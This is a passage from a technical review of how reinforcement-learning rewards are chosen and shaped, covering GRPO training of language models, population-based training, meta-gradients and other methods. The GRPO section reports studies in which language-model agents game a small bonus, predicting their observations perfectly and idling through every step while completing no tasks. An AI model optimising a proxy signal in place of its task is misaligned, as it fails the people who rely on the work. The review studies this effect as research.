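Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting agent with videos of the best agent from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, although it ran somewhat slower.

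### Human preference as fitness

Hazra and colleagues use human comparisons to select reward programs. In every generation, ten people each watch 20 pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better behaviour in each pair. Seven generations require 1,400 judgements. An Elo formula turns these choices into a fitness for each reward program, so nobody has to write a task score. The raters also tick boxes for what was good or needed improvement, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it writes new programs.

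The experiment compares human judgements with written scores, and a population with Eureka's single parent. A fresh group of people rated the best agents from each version. All ratings started at 1,500:

| Task | One parent, written score | Population, written score | One parent, human judgement | Population, human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,411 | 1,529 | 1,499 | 1,575 |
| Humanoid running | 1,434 | 1,514 | 1,557 | 1,586 |
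| Hand opening a door | 1,443 | 1,524 | 1,522 | 1,594 |

Human judgement raised the ratings by 46 to 123 points, and keeping a population raised them by 29 to 118. Under the usual formula, an agent rated 80 points higher is preferred in 61% of comparisons. Agents trained on expert-designed rewards came last in all three tasks. The human driver, rated 1,586, scored slightly higher than the best driving agent.

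People unsurprisingly prefer agents selected by people, but human selection also led to higher results on the written scores, which it had not used. Hazra and colleagues attribute this to the detail in the raters' comments, since the automatic feedback for running and door opening contained little besides speed or the number of steps. Because the comparison changed both the fitness measure and the information GPT-4 received, it can't show how much each contributed. An experiment that kept the raters' comments but selected by the written score would separate the two.

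Demonstrations can also replace a written score. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to combine pairs of reward functions for agents that learn by imitation. It keeps the reward functions whose agents' behaviour has the smallest Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) from the demonstrations. This method needs examples of good behaviour, whereas the raters in *REvolve* only have to recognise it. But those raters see only short clips, so a fault that rarely appears, such as a crash after several minutes of good driving, may not affect a reward's fitness.

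## Dense rewards in the training of language models

The language models in the reward searches wrote rewards for simulated robots, but a language model can also be the agent that learns. Its policy then chooses the next piece of text. An episode may be one worked solution to a maths problem, or a longer task in which the model issues commands and reads the results. An outcome reward is sparse and comes from a check at the end, which compares the final answer with the correct one or runs a program against a test suite. A process reward is dense and scores the steps along the way. The scores may come from people who label steps, from a second model trained to judge them, or from how often the model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step.

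### How GRPO uses a score

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models, samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with one another:

```
advantage of attempt i  =  (Rᵢ − average of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε)
```

R is the reward of an attempt, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, and R is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every word of an attempt gets the same credit, so the credit assignment problem remains.

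A group in which every attempt fails has no differences to learn from. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this happens to 66% of groups of eight if a model solves a task 5% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, it happens to 92%.

Designers can add dense scores to R before GRPO compares the attempts, or add them afterwards to the credit for individual steps. In the first case, GRPO also divides the dense scores by the group's standard deviation, which can have drastic effects.

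### What step scores cost

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested dense scores of the second kind on six small models, mostly on problems from a collection of competition mathematics. To compute their main dense reward, they cut each solution at five points and sampled four new continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment's reward is the change in this estimate over the segment. The reward is therefore a difference of potentials, where the potential is an estimate of the expected outcome, the best possible kind of potential.

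The estimate requires generating much more text than the solution itself. Five cuts with four continuations each make 20 continuations per solution. If the continuations average half the length of a solution, they contain ten times as much text as the solution, or 91% of everything the model generates. This matches the share Singh and colleagues measured. With the same amount of generated text, training updated the model 584 times with plain GRPO but only 50 times with the dense reward.

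After equal numbers of updates, the dense reward led by 1.5 percentage points on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The ranking reversed once costs counted. The table gives the difference in accuracy from plain GRPO over 12 training runs per method:

| Continuations per cut | Equal generated text | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

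These comparisons stop early, when the dense reward has had few updates. In a further experiment with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues trained four dense methods for as long as plain GRPO took to use its whole text budget, and none did better than plain GRPO. The two closest trailed by 1.1 points, though for one of them the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also replaced the continuations with a small predictor of success. One version gained 0.7 points for the same amount of text, but fitting the predictor took time, and at equal training time it was 0.7 points behind.

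So far the dense reward was wasteful but not misleading. A separate experiment varied its weight while keeping the number of updates equal. At weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the results stayed within 3 points of plain GRPO, but at a weight of 5 the model fell 12.4 points below it. Throughout this decline, the part of the update that only a dense reward can supply still pointed almost exactly in the direction that should raise accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, because a standard measure of the difference between two policies showed that the model had moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as with low weights. As with the thirst penalty in the gridworld, the harm depended on the size of the reward.

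They also tried to predict those results without training, by estimating how much a reward's updates on fixed samples should improve accuracy per unit of text. This test ranked the three rewards in the table correctly, but it overestimated the accuracy reached with every reward they checked by about one to two points. A designer could use it to discard poor rewards without a training run, but not to choose between good ones that differ by a point.

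### A small bonus that takes over

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, added a dense reward before the comparison within groups. The agents were language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, working mainly in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Each attempt lasts at most 50 steps, and success earns 10 and failure 0. At every step the agent predicted parts of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The dense reward was 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step.

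These changes cancel over an episode except for the first and last scores, so the bonus can add at most 0.1 in total, a hundredth of the reward for success. The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover this bonus, even though it looks like safe shaping, because the potential depends on the agent's predictions as well as the state of the world.

With this bonus, the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without it. Models of all three sizes ended up predicting perfectly, using all 50 steps and completing nothing. Wang names the effect after the dark-room problem, the puzzle of why a creature that tries to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room.

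The cause is the division by the standard deviation. An invented group of four attempts shows how it works:

```
four failures, small bonuses        0.00    0.02    0.04    0.06
advantages                         −1.34   −0.45   +0.45   +1.34

bonuses ten times smaller           0.000   0.002   0.004   0.006
advantages                         −1.34   −0.45   +0.45   +1.34

two failures and two successes      0       0       10      10
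advantages                         −1      −1      +1      +1
```

When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in their bonuses, and dividing by the group's spread magnifies those differences. A difference of 0.06 then has at least as much influence as a difference of 10 in a group with both successes and failures. The weight of the bonus cancels out as long as the bonus accounts for most of the spread. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and training collapsed with all three. An agent that seeks predictable situations also succeeds less often, which produces more groups without a success and makes the collapse worse.

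Further runs with the 4-billion model isolate the cause:

| Bonus | Treatment of groups | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | standard GRPO | 49.5% |
| prediction | standard GRPO | 1.0% |
| prediction | groups without a success dropped | 39.6% |
| prediction | no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| none | no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| random, with the same spread | standard GRPO | 23.4% |

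Each figure is the average of a run's last six checks, each of 32 episodes, and has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Most rows are single runs, so the difference between 51.6% and 52.6% is too small to be meaningful. The collapse is well supported because it occurred in all eleven runs that kept both the prediction bonus and the usual division.

Wang concludes that the way a signal enters training matters, not its content. The fourth row supports this, because the same bonus was harmless without the division. But the last row suggests that content matters too. A random bonus, which the agent couldn't influence, did a lot of damage but didn't drive success to zero. Success fell to zero only when the agent could raise the bonus by doing something other than the task.

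### When the bonus measures progress

Hu and colleagues also rely on dense rewards to distinguish between failed attempts, and this helped in their experiments. They built 1,170 long computer tasks, such as restoring a database from damaged files. Their program constructs the correct solution and then damages the files, so after every turn it can measure how much of the agent's work is right. An attempt earns 0.25 times its final progress score, which lies between 0 and 1, plus 1 if it passes the final check. Unfinished work can therefore earn at most 0.25.

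When no attempt in a group passes, the factor of 0.25 cancels, as Wang's weight did, and the model is trained only on progress. In a comparison with a 9-billion-parameter model, training on the final check alone left the mean score on a separate set of tasks unchanged at 0.25, while adding the progress reward raised it to 0.29. The share of tasks that the model fully solved in at least one of five attempts rose from 0.06 to 0.11. These fractions are consistent with a set of 18 tasks, which would make the second improvement a single extra task, so the evidence is weak.

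The dense reward also used less compute here, at 9.0 GPU-hours per training step compared with 16.7. A program computes the progress score, so the model doesn't have to write extra continuations. Training on the final check alone probably also wastes more attempts, because a group of attempts that all get the same result contributes nothing.

Another version rewarded the agent at every turn for its current level of progress instead of the change in progress. The mean score was again 0.29, but more attempts reached the text limit before the agent submitted its work. As with other recurring bonuses, the agent could collect more reward by staying in a good position.

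The two studies suggest that GRPO turns a small dense reward into the main objective wherever all attempts fail. This helps if the reward measures progress on the task, but can do serious harm if it measures something else. However, the studies differed in their tasks, their models and the details of how they compared attempts within a group, and no experiment swaps the two rewards while keeping the rest fixed.

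### Three measures of progress on web tasks

Progress is often harder to define than in a task built backwards from its solution. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures of progress on simulated websites. The first rewards visible changes, such as clicks and edits to a form. In the second, a language model looks at the pages and estimates how much of the task is done. The third queries the website's database, for example to check whether the right product is in the cart.

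The measures can differ sharply. Before repairs, the "Add to cart" button on one of the websites changed the page but put nothing in the cart. A reward for visible changes would have counted this as progress.

The researchers collected attempts from partly trained agents on new tasks and compared each attempt's final progress score with whether it succeeded. The database measure was the most accurate, and attempts it scored at 0.7 succeeded roughly 70% of the time. The language model's estimates were the second most accurate, but they were too high when a page looked right and the hidden records were wrong. The measure of visible changes was the least accurate and gave high scores to many failed attempts.

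Zhang and colleagues trained agents with and without the database reward, but they did not train agents on each measure to see which produced the most successes. Their test may also overstate the accuracy of the two weaker measures, because a measure can become less accurate once an agent learns to maximise it. On new websites, agents trained with the database reward completed 58.7% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for agents rewarded only for success. These agents were networks with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained with PPO, rather than language models, but designers of language-model agents have to choose between the same kinds of measure.

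### Choosing a reward or choosing a checkpoint

These comparisons all use final outcomes to judge dense rewards, but in two-tier training the outcomes also determine which reward is used next. This could happen in a population, in a search over reward weights, or through a rubric (a list of criteria for scoring answers) that designers revise based on results from held-out tasks.

Choosing the best checkpoint is much more limited, because it selects a policy without changing the reward. Training programs save copies of a model at intervals, called checkpoints, and designers often keep the one with the best validation score. Wang's 4-billion-parameter agent, for example, reached a success rate of 34.4% at step 25, before its collapse. Keeping that checkpoint would have avoided the fall to 1.0%, but the model would still have been worse than one trained without the bonus, which reached 49.5%.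 To get that result, the designer had to drop the bonus and train again.

By this standard, most of the 2026 studies compare rewards without an outer process. Wang reports 74 training set-ups, each planned in advance, and Singh and colleagues evaluated every model at a fixed point in training without choosing among checkpoints. A designer can pick a reward from such results, but the researchers did not feed them into another round of training in these experiments.

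Zhang and colleagues come closer, because they chose their reward weights by results on a validation set. They settled on 0.5 for progress, −0.2 for a rejected change to the database and −0.01 for each step. They chose once, before the main experiments, which is the simplest form of selecting reward weights. They don't report how agents with other reward weights would have done, so the benefit of choosing is unknown.

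*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* searches over 50 reward programs for a language model, but it selects among them using the test questions. None of these studies compares evolving reward weights with fixed ones on tasks that were not used to select the rewards, and neither do the football and robot-hand experiments.

### Obstacles to a population of language models

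PBT is difficult to use with large models because it requires so much compute. Hu and colleagues needed about four days on four nodes (multi-processor machines) of B200 processors to train a model with 27 billion parameters. PBT gave consistent gains only with 20 or more agents, and training 20 of these models in parallel would occupy 80 nodes for the same four days.

Chance differences between runs are a problem at any size. Singh and colleagues also tested a method that changes which problems the model trains on but not the reward. Its true benefit on one small model was about 1.7 points, yet it won only 42 of 54 paired comparisons. A program that compared one run of each method would have picked the worse one about a fifth of the time, even though the paired runs shared training and test samples.

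Wang found a far larger spread between runs. When the 8-billion-parameter model was also trained to reproduce correct predictions, without being rewarded for them, two of three runs ended with no successes, while the third completed 85% of tasks in the final test. With only one run, this method could have looked like the best in the study or one of the worst.

Early comparisons would also have been misleading. The 4-billion-parameter agent with the prediction bonus did better for a while than the agent without it, then collapsed. Population-based training that compared the agents before the collapse would have copied the harmful bonus. Once every agent had the bonus, raising or lowering its weight by 20% would not have helped, because the weight cancels when GRPO compares attempts. The program would have had to remove the bonus or change how GRPO makes that comparison. Copying a healthy network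 in time would also have mattered, since none of Wang's attempts to retrain a collapsed agent succeeded.

As with the robot hands, a population could also improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. For example, in Singh and colleagues' experiments, doubling the learning rate of plain GRPO raised one small model's accuracy by 1.9 points.

For small models, the compute required is a weaker reason not to use population-based training. Singh and colleagues carried out 1,668 training runs in 1,468 GPU-hours, or about 53 minutes each. At that rate, a population of 20 would take about 18 GPU-hours, and repeating the whole experiment 20 times would take about 350. But the results might not hold for larger models. In ALFWorld, Wang's extra exercise never caused a collapse with the 4-billion-parameter model, and problems appeared only with the 8-billion-parameter model.

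## How fast selection works, what it costs and what else does the job

Training a population of language models would be expensive, and even if it succeeded, it might not show whether selecting the reward had helped. Most of the experiments with games and robots leave this unclear too. In the last column of the table, "yes" means at least one comparison changed only how the reward was chosen.

| Case | What varies | What selects | Candidates | Do agents inherit networks? | Is reward selection isolated? |
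|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry-thirsty gridworld | four reward values | fitness over a life | 3,240 rewards | no | yes |
| Capture the Flag | 13 reward weights, learning settings | ratings from matches | 30 agents | yes | partly |
| Two-a-side football | 4 reward weights, their discount factors, learning settings | ratings from matches | 32 agents | yes | no |
| Humanoid football | the same, plus the influence of the drills | match results, by Nash averaging | 16 agents | yes | no |
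| Rover teams | networks only | team reward | 10 teams and a learner | yes | the reward never changes |
| Robot hands | 5 reward coefficients, discount factor, PPO settings | successes in a row | 8 to 32 agents | yes | no |
| Walking robots (AutoRL) | reward weights | distance or height | up to 1,000 agents | no | yes |
| Reward programs (Eureka) | the whole reward function | task score | 16 per round, five rounds | no | yes |

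Capture the Flag is marked "partly" because its evolved rewards also covered more events than Quake's points and included penalties. In the three cases marked "yes", a new agent was trained with each reward. When agents copy one another's networks, a rising score may come from the networks, the learning settings or the reward. None of the studies trained a second population that kept the same starting weights throughout, which would separate these three causes.

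Copying saves time because no agent has to start again from nothing. How much it saves depends on how often the program copies the right agent.

### How many games it takes to see a difference

Suppose that a new reward raises an agent's chance of beating its rivals from 50% to 53%. The win rate over n games varies by chance, and its standard error measures the typical size of that variation. A common rule is to trust a difference once it reaches two standard errors:

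```
standard error  =  √( p(1 − p) / n )  ≈  0.5 / √n      for p near 0.5

2 × 0.5 / √n  =  0.03
√n            =  33.3
n             ≈  1,100 games
```

Halving the difference quadruples the number of games:

| True win rate | Games until the difference from 50% equals two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 70% | 25 |
| 60% | 100 |
| 55% | 400 |
| 53% | 1,100 |
| 51% | 10,000 |

These numbers are optimistic. After 1,100 games, an agent with a true win rate of 53% still falls short of the two-standard-error mark about half the time. It needs about 2,500 games to pass that mark five times out of six. (Draws reduce the numbers somewhat, because a result that counts as half a win varies less.)

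Selection in two-a-side football acted on small differences, since an agent copied a rival when its expected win rate against that rival fell below 47%. In Capture the Flag, mixed teams made small differences even harder to detect. If two copies of agent A would beat two copies of agent B in 53% of games, the rating formula puts A about 10 points ahead of B. Replacing B with A in one of two equal teams raises that team's chance of winning from 50% to only 51.5%, and detecting this takes about 4,400 games. Agents played 1,000 matches between changes. If A and B each played that many in that position, A would have the better record only about three times in four.

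Large differences are much easier to detect. If two copies of one agent would win 70% of games against two copies of another, the better agent's advantage shows in mixed teams within about 90 games. Selection can therefore remove a very harmful reward quickly, but a slightly harmful one may survive for a long time. This may be what happened to the teamwork rewards in humanoid football.

Playing more games measures the current policy more accurately, but it doesn't show whether the policy is strong because of a good reward or a lucky training run. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) measured how much a population gains from luck alone. They gave 32 agents identical, fixed settings and let weak agents copy the networks of strong ones. On two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, this population did better than 32 agents that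 trained separately. Because the settings never changed, the whole improvement came from copying networks from lucky runs. A population's success is therefore weak evidence that its final settings are good, and presumably the same is true of its rewards.

### How a bad reward spreads

An agent can also lead the population because of what its network learned earlier, and pass on a reward that has since become worse. Suppose one agent in a population of 32 leads the others by 100 rating points. A mutation then worsens its reward, so it gains 10 fewer points per round than they do. It stays ahead for ten rounds. If one other agent copies each holder of the bad reward in every round, the number of holders doubles each round, and the whole population has the bad reward after five rounds. From then on, all the agents improve more slowly, and only a new mutation can produce a better reward because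 no agent has one to copy.

Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a harmful gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. Training a new agent for every reward avoids this problem but requires a full training run each time. A test that needs less compute would give several rewards to copies of the same network and compare how much each copy improves. Each reward's score would still depend on the chosen network, but it would not include improvements produced by an earlier reward.

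MF-PBT, a method from Doulazmi and colleagues, separates networks from settings in another way. It divides the population into groups that select at different intervals. An agent in a slow group that does worse than one from a faster group may copy the faster agent's network, but it gets its settings from the best agent in its own group. When the better agent comes from a slower group, the program copies both its network and its settings. Results were worse in an ablation that always copied the two together. The settings were the learning rate and a bonus for varied actions, so the experiment supports separating networks from rewards, but only by analogy.

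### Why selection favours quick gains

The groups have different selection intervals because frequent selection makes PBT keep the settings that score best now, even if others would lead to a better agent later.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each learning step, shows the problem clearly. Large steps help a network find good solutions, while small steps improve the solution it already has. Reducing the rate therefore tends to raise the score at once. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found that PBT reduced it far too early when training networks to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection. They recorded the sequence of learning rates behind the best network of each experiment, then trained a new network from scratch with that sequence:

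| Source of the learning rates | Networks trained at once | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|---|
| PBT | 50 | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 22 | 76.0% |
| FIRE PBT | 50 | 76.5% |
| Schedule tuned by hand | 50 | 76.6% |

FIRE PBT was designed to fix this. With 50 networks, it forms four groups of eight and uses the other 18 as evaluators. The first group works like ordinary PBT. To judge a network from a later group, an evaluator copies it, trains the copy with the best settings from the group before, and measures how fast the copy improves. A network that scores poorly now can survive if it responds well to further training. The method assumes that when two networks perform equally well under similar settings, the one that improves faster will end up better. FIRE PBT with only 22 networks beat ordinary PBT with 50, so PBT's problem was its selection rule rather than its population size.

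Dalibard and Jaderberg also report faster learning and higher final scores than PBT on two simulated walking tasks, but they did not use the method on rewards. If the settings included reward weights, the evaluators would score an early reward by how well it prepares a network for a later reward. That would suit a dense reward that teaches basic skills and then stops being useful.

Researchers could test the rewards separately by recording the sequence of reward weights behind the best agent in a game and training new agents on that sequence. The new agents would inherit nothing from earlier networks, so if they did well, the rewards would explain why. The published comparisons for Capture the Flag and football include no such test.

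Doulazmi and colleagues avoid having to predict future performance by letting some agents train for longer before they are compared. Their 32 agents form four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. The comparison includes ordinary PBT, which selects every million steps, and random search, which involves no copying. The scores are averages of the middle half of seven runs:

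| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
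| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, PBT was ahead of random search after 50 million steps but gained almost nothing in the next 950 million, while random search more than doubled its score. After a billion steps, PBT trailed random search on every task except Hopper. In one run on the humanoid, PBT stopped improving after 340 million steps. The researchers describe solutions such as running on one leg, which score well but are hard to leave because every small change lowers the reward.

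They identify two causes. Selection can push a setting such as the learning rate so low that agents stop discovering anything new. Repeated copying can also fill the population with near-identical networks, which can hold PBT back even when all settings are fixed.

Slower selection helped. Most of the populations that selected every 10, 25 or 50 million steps did better than random search, though the best interval differed between tasks. A longer interval makes comparisons between rewards fairer but leaves fewer chances to correct them. A population that selects every 50 million steps has only 20 rounds of selection in a billion steps. If a reward weight has a 20% chance of changing each round, as in the experiments with robot hands, it changes about four times at most.

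Short-sighted selection is likely to favor a misleading dense reward, because such a reward often teaches something useful at first. For example, chasing the ball works better than standing still until the opponents learn to pass. The language-model agent with a bonus for predictable observations also did better than its rival for a while, but then its success rate fell almost to zero.

### What a population costs

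Training agents in parallel saves time, but the computation still grows with the size of the population. One ImageNet run by Dalibard and Jaderberg took about 4 TPU-core-days (days of work for one core of Google's specialised processors), so an experiment with 50 networks took about 200. Each of their walking experiments used 160 TPU-core-days and 160,000 CPU-days. The speed of the simulator can matter more than the size of the population. With a much faster simulator, Doulazmi and colleagues trained 32 humanoid agents for 3 billion steps in about 30 hours on two graphics processors.

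In *BiERL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) think PBT takes too much computation because it runs so many agents at once. They replace it with a second network that adjusts the settings of one evolving agent during training. To save computation, they judge each adjustment by the agent's return after a single learning step, which again favors quick gains. Their method also tunes settings such as the noise level, not rewards.

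*Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help* (Kumaresan, 2026) proposes a test for predicting whether an outer loop will help before running it. Kumaresan puts the compute for an evolutionary outer loop at usually 100 to 1,000 times that of the gradient learning inside it. He gives no measurements for this range, but one of his own plans, with 16 candidates over 50 generations (800 rounds of training and testing), falls within it. PBT with 20 to 40 agents falls below the range, while AutoRL's 1,000 training runs are at the top of it.

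The test starts with cheap methods, such as random choices, fixed settings and statistics computed once from gradients. All of them are measured on the score that the project will finally use:

```
R  =  s / G

s  =  improvement from the best one-off gradient statistic
G  =  improvement from the best cheap method of any kind

if R is 90% or more, don't build the outer loop
```

Kumaresan analyses two cases from his own laboratory, both about the parameters of language models. In one, evolving specialised parts of a model seemed to improve its predictions, but further analysis showed that the gain came from a fixed change in how the model chose among those parts. In the other, the plan was to evolve the choice of which parameters to train. Choosing them with a simple gradient statistic gave an improvement of 0.324 to 0.344, compared with 0.302 from training all the parameters. R was about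 100% in both cases. In the second case, the test took 50 to 70 GPU-hours and avoided an evolutionary search that he estimates would have taken over 400.

He acknowledges that two cases are very little evidence for a general rule, and he chose the 90% threshold by convention. The planned search in the second case never ran, so nobody knows whether it would have failed. In the only example where R was low and evolution won, the problem was artificial and its set-up gave evolution part of the answer.

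The formula can also mislead when applied to reward selection, because G includes only the low-compute methods and R can be 100% even when all of them are poor. If the best gradient statistic improves a score by 2 points and no other low-compute method does better, following the rule means rejecting an outer loop that might have gained 30. A better check would be to train a few agents on fixed rewards and measure how far the best one falls short of a useful result. If the gap is large, selection has room to help, though it may still not succeed.

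### Following the gradient of the outcome

A meta-gradient replaces trial and error with calculus. The program asks how a small change in the reward would alter the next learning step, and how that step would alter the outcome. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, use a network with parameters η to produce an added reward. The policy, with parameters θ, learns from the task's reward plus this added reward:

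```
learning step:    θ′  =  θ + α · ∇_θ J_total(θ, η)

meta-gradient:    ∇_η J_task(θ′)  =  ∇_θ′ J_task(θ′) · ∇_η θ′

reward update:    η′  =  η + β · ∇_η J_task(θ′)
```

J_total is the expected return from both rewards, and J_task is the return from the task's reward alone. α and β are the two step sizes. The first factor in the middle line measures how the task result changes with the policy, and the second measures how the new policy changes with the added reward. Their product gives the direction in which to adjust the added reward.

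In the game of tags and captures, this removes the need to drift to the threshold. Let p be the share of games in which an agent uses the capturing style, and let c again be the capture weight:

```
inner return     =  p(2 + 2c) + (1 − p)(10 + 0.5c)

learning step:   p′  =  p + α(1.5c − 8)

games won        =  0.3 + 0.4p′

effect of c      =  0.4 × 1.5α  =  0.6α
```

At c = 4, the learning step reduces p by 2α. At c = 4.8, it reduces p by only 0.8α. Both agents move towards the worse style, but the second moves more slowly, so it wins slightly more often after the step. The meta-gradient is positive at both values and raises c long before capturing yields more inner reward than tagging. PBT compared agents that had already settled on tagging, so 4.8 gave no advantage over 4.

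The calculation depends on knowing how wins change with p, and an agent that never tries the capturing style gets no information about this from its games. Zheng and colleagues estimate the first factor with an ordinary policy gradient on the task's reward, so the estimate is very noisy when that reward comes only at the end of a long match. The outer level then has the same credit assignment problem that the dense reward was meant to ease, whereas PBT only has to count wins.

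Their experiments partly avoided this difficulty by using the score in Atari games, which usually changes more often than a win or loss occurs. They compared agents on 15 games, with five runs of 50 million steps each. The learned reward helped on most but not all of the games. Its plotted results are the best from a search over 24 combinations of two extra settings, while the ordinary agent kept its standard settings, so part of the advantage may come from the search.

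A one-step meta-gradient also accounts only for the inner reward's effect on the next learning step. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) instead trains the reward to increase the return over an agent's whole lifetime. The program repeatedly starts a new agent on a new task, lets it take several learning steps, and uses a second network to estimate the return over the rest of its lifetime. This approach addresses the optimal reward problem from the gridworld studies with gradients instead of an exhaustive search.

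*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) trains a reward network using only sparse task rewards. New agents that learned from this network succeeded more often than agents trained on either the sparse reward or a hand-shaped one. But training the reward network requires a set of similar tasks and can take a lot of compute. The method suits a designer who will train many agents on related tasks, but it makes little sense for a single agent.

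Evolution can also search for a rule that an agent learns with throughout its lifetime. In OpenAI's Evolved Policy Gradients, an outer process evolves the loss function, the quantity an agent learns by minimising, and selects loss functions by how well agents perform after training with them. When a loss was evolved on four-legged robots that walked to targets on the right, new robots trained with it could also learn to walk to targets on the left. However, each loss works for only one small family of tasks.

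More ambitious work of this kind learns the update rule itself. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) conclude that automated methods may in future lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms. According to a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), their rule outperformed earlier hand-designed ones on Atari and also worked on three other sets of games that weren't used to discover it. A version learned from more varied environments performed better still. These results show that a search for learning rules can scale up, but they don't test what happens when the reward is wrong.

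Direct comparisons between these approaches are hard to find. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes "a severe lack of comparison" between methods of this general kind. Zheng and colleagues compared their agents with ordinary learners, and Doulazmi and colleagues deliberately considered only population methods and random search, so neither study shows whether a meta-gradient or a population finds better rewards with the same computation.

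Until someone runs that test, the choice between a meta-gradient and a population depends mainly on the task. A meta-gradient can adjust thousands of reward parameters with one agent, and it can change their signs, as it did for the reversed reward in the pole-balancing experiment. It is better when feedback is fairly frequent and the designer can differentiate through the learning step. A population is better when the only reliable signal is a rare win, or when the learning program can't be differentiated.

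### Choosing among a few reward mixtures

If the designer already has a short list of plausible rewards, a bandit algorithm can choose among them. It repeatedly picks one, usually the one with the best results so far, but tries the others often enough to detect if they improve.

Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), the first agent to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari collection, uses game scores to choose among a family of policies. Each policy has its own discount factor and its own weight on a bonus for exploring. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm picks a policy, choosing more often those that have earned higher scores. It can favour exploration early in training and policies that concentrate on the score later.

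The policies in the family share what they learn, so the agent doesn't have to train a separate network from scratch for each mixture. A mixture that does badly also stays on the list, whereas a population can lose a reward for good when the last agent using it copies another agent. But the bandit can choose only among the mixtures the designer listed, and its results are subject to the same noise as PBT's. With ten mixtures and win rates that differ by 3 percentage points, ranking them reliably would take on the order of 10,000 games, and the policies would keep changing during those games. A bandit is therefore most useful when episodes are short and the mixtures differ a lot.

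### Fading out the dense reward

A designer who trusts the outcome but needs the dense reward to get learning started can reduce the dense reward on a schedule. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal and colleagues (2017) trained simulated wrestlers and other competing bodies this way, gradually replacing a dense reward for basic movement with a reward for winning.

In the game of tags and captures, suppose that the capture weight stays at 4 and the designer multiplies the tag reward by a factor f that falls from 1 to 0:

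```
tagging play:     10f + 2
capturing play:    2f + 8

capturing play earns more when 8f < 6, that is, when f < 0.75
```

The inner reward stops being misleading once the fading schedule has removed a quarter of the tag reward. The schedule is certain to cross this threshold, so no population has to find it by chance. Fading requires only one agent, so it needs the least compute of these remedies.

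Fading out the dense reward works only if the reward that remains is both correct and learnable. In Capture the Flag, an agent rewarded only for the match result, with a discount factor of 0.99, would get almost no guidance for the first four minutes of a match. Training may stall if the dense reward fades before the agent has learned to navigate, but if it fades too late, the agent may have learned a habit that is hard to undo. The designer has to choose the schedule without knowing when the agent will be ready, whereas selection can respond to results. For the bonus that rewarded a language-model agent for accurate predictions, gradual fading would probably not have helped, because GRPO cancelled the bonus's weight wherever every attempt failed.

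### Keeping the teacher's knowledge and dropping its reward

Another approach trains one agent on the dense reward and passes on only part of what it learned. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what the car will observe next, and practise on its predictions.

A teacher first trains on a dense reward for speed, progress and staying in lane, with penalties for collisions. The researchers then freeze it. A student trains on a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. As it drives, an extra training term pulls its internal description of the road, and its predictions of how that will change, towards the teacher's. The student never copies the teacher's actions or its estimates of future reward, so it has to work out how to drive for itself.

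In one task, the car follows a route. In the other, it overtakes a slower car and returns to its lane. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Route, training roads | Route, new roads | Overtaking, training roads | Overtaking, new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward (the teacher) | 69.5 | 40.3 | 95.3 | 0.2 |
| Sparse reward | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
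| Sparse reward with relabelled goals | 66.3 | 45.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Sparse reward with the teacher's world model | 92.5 | 49.5 | 93.2 | 6.2 |

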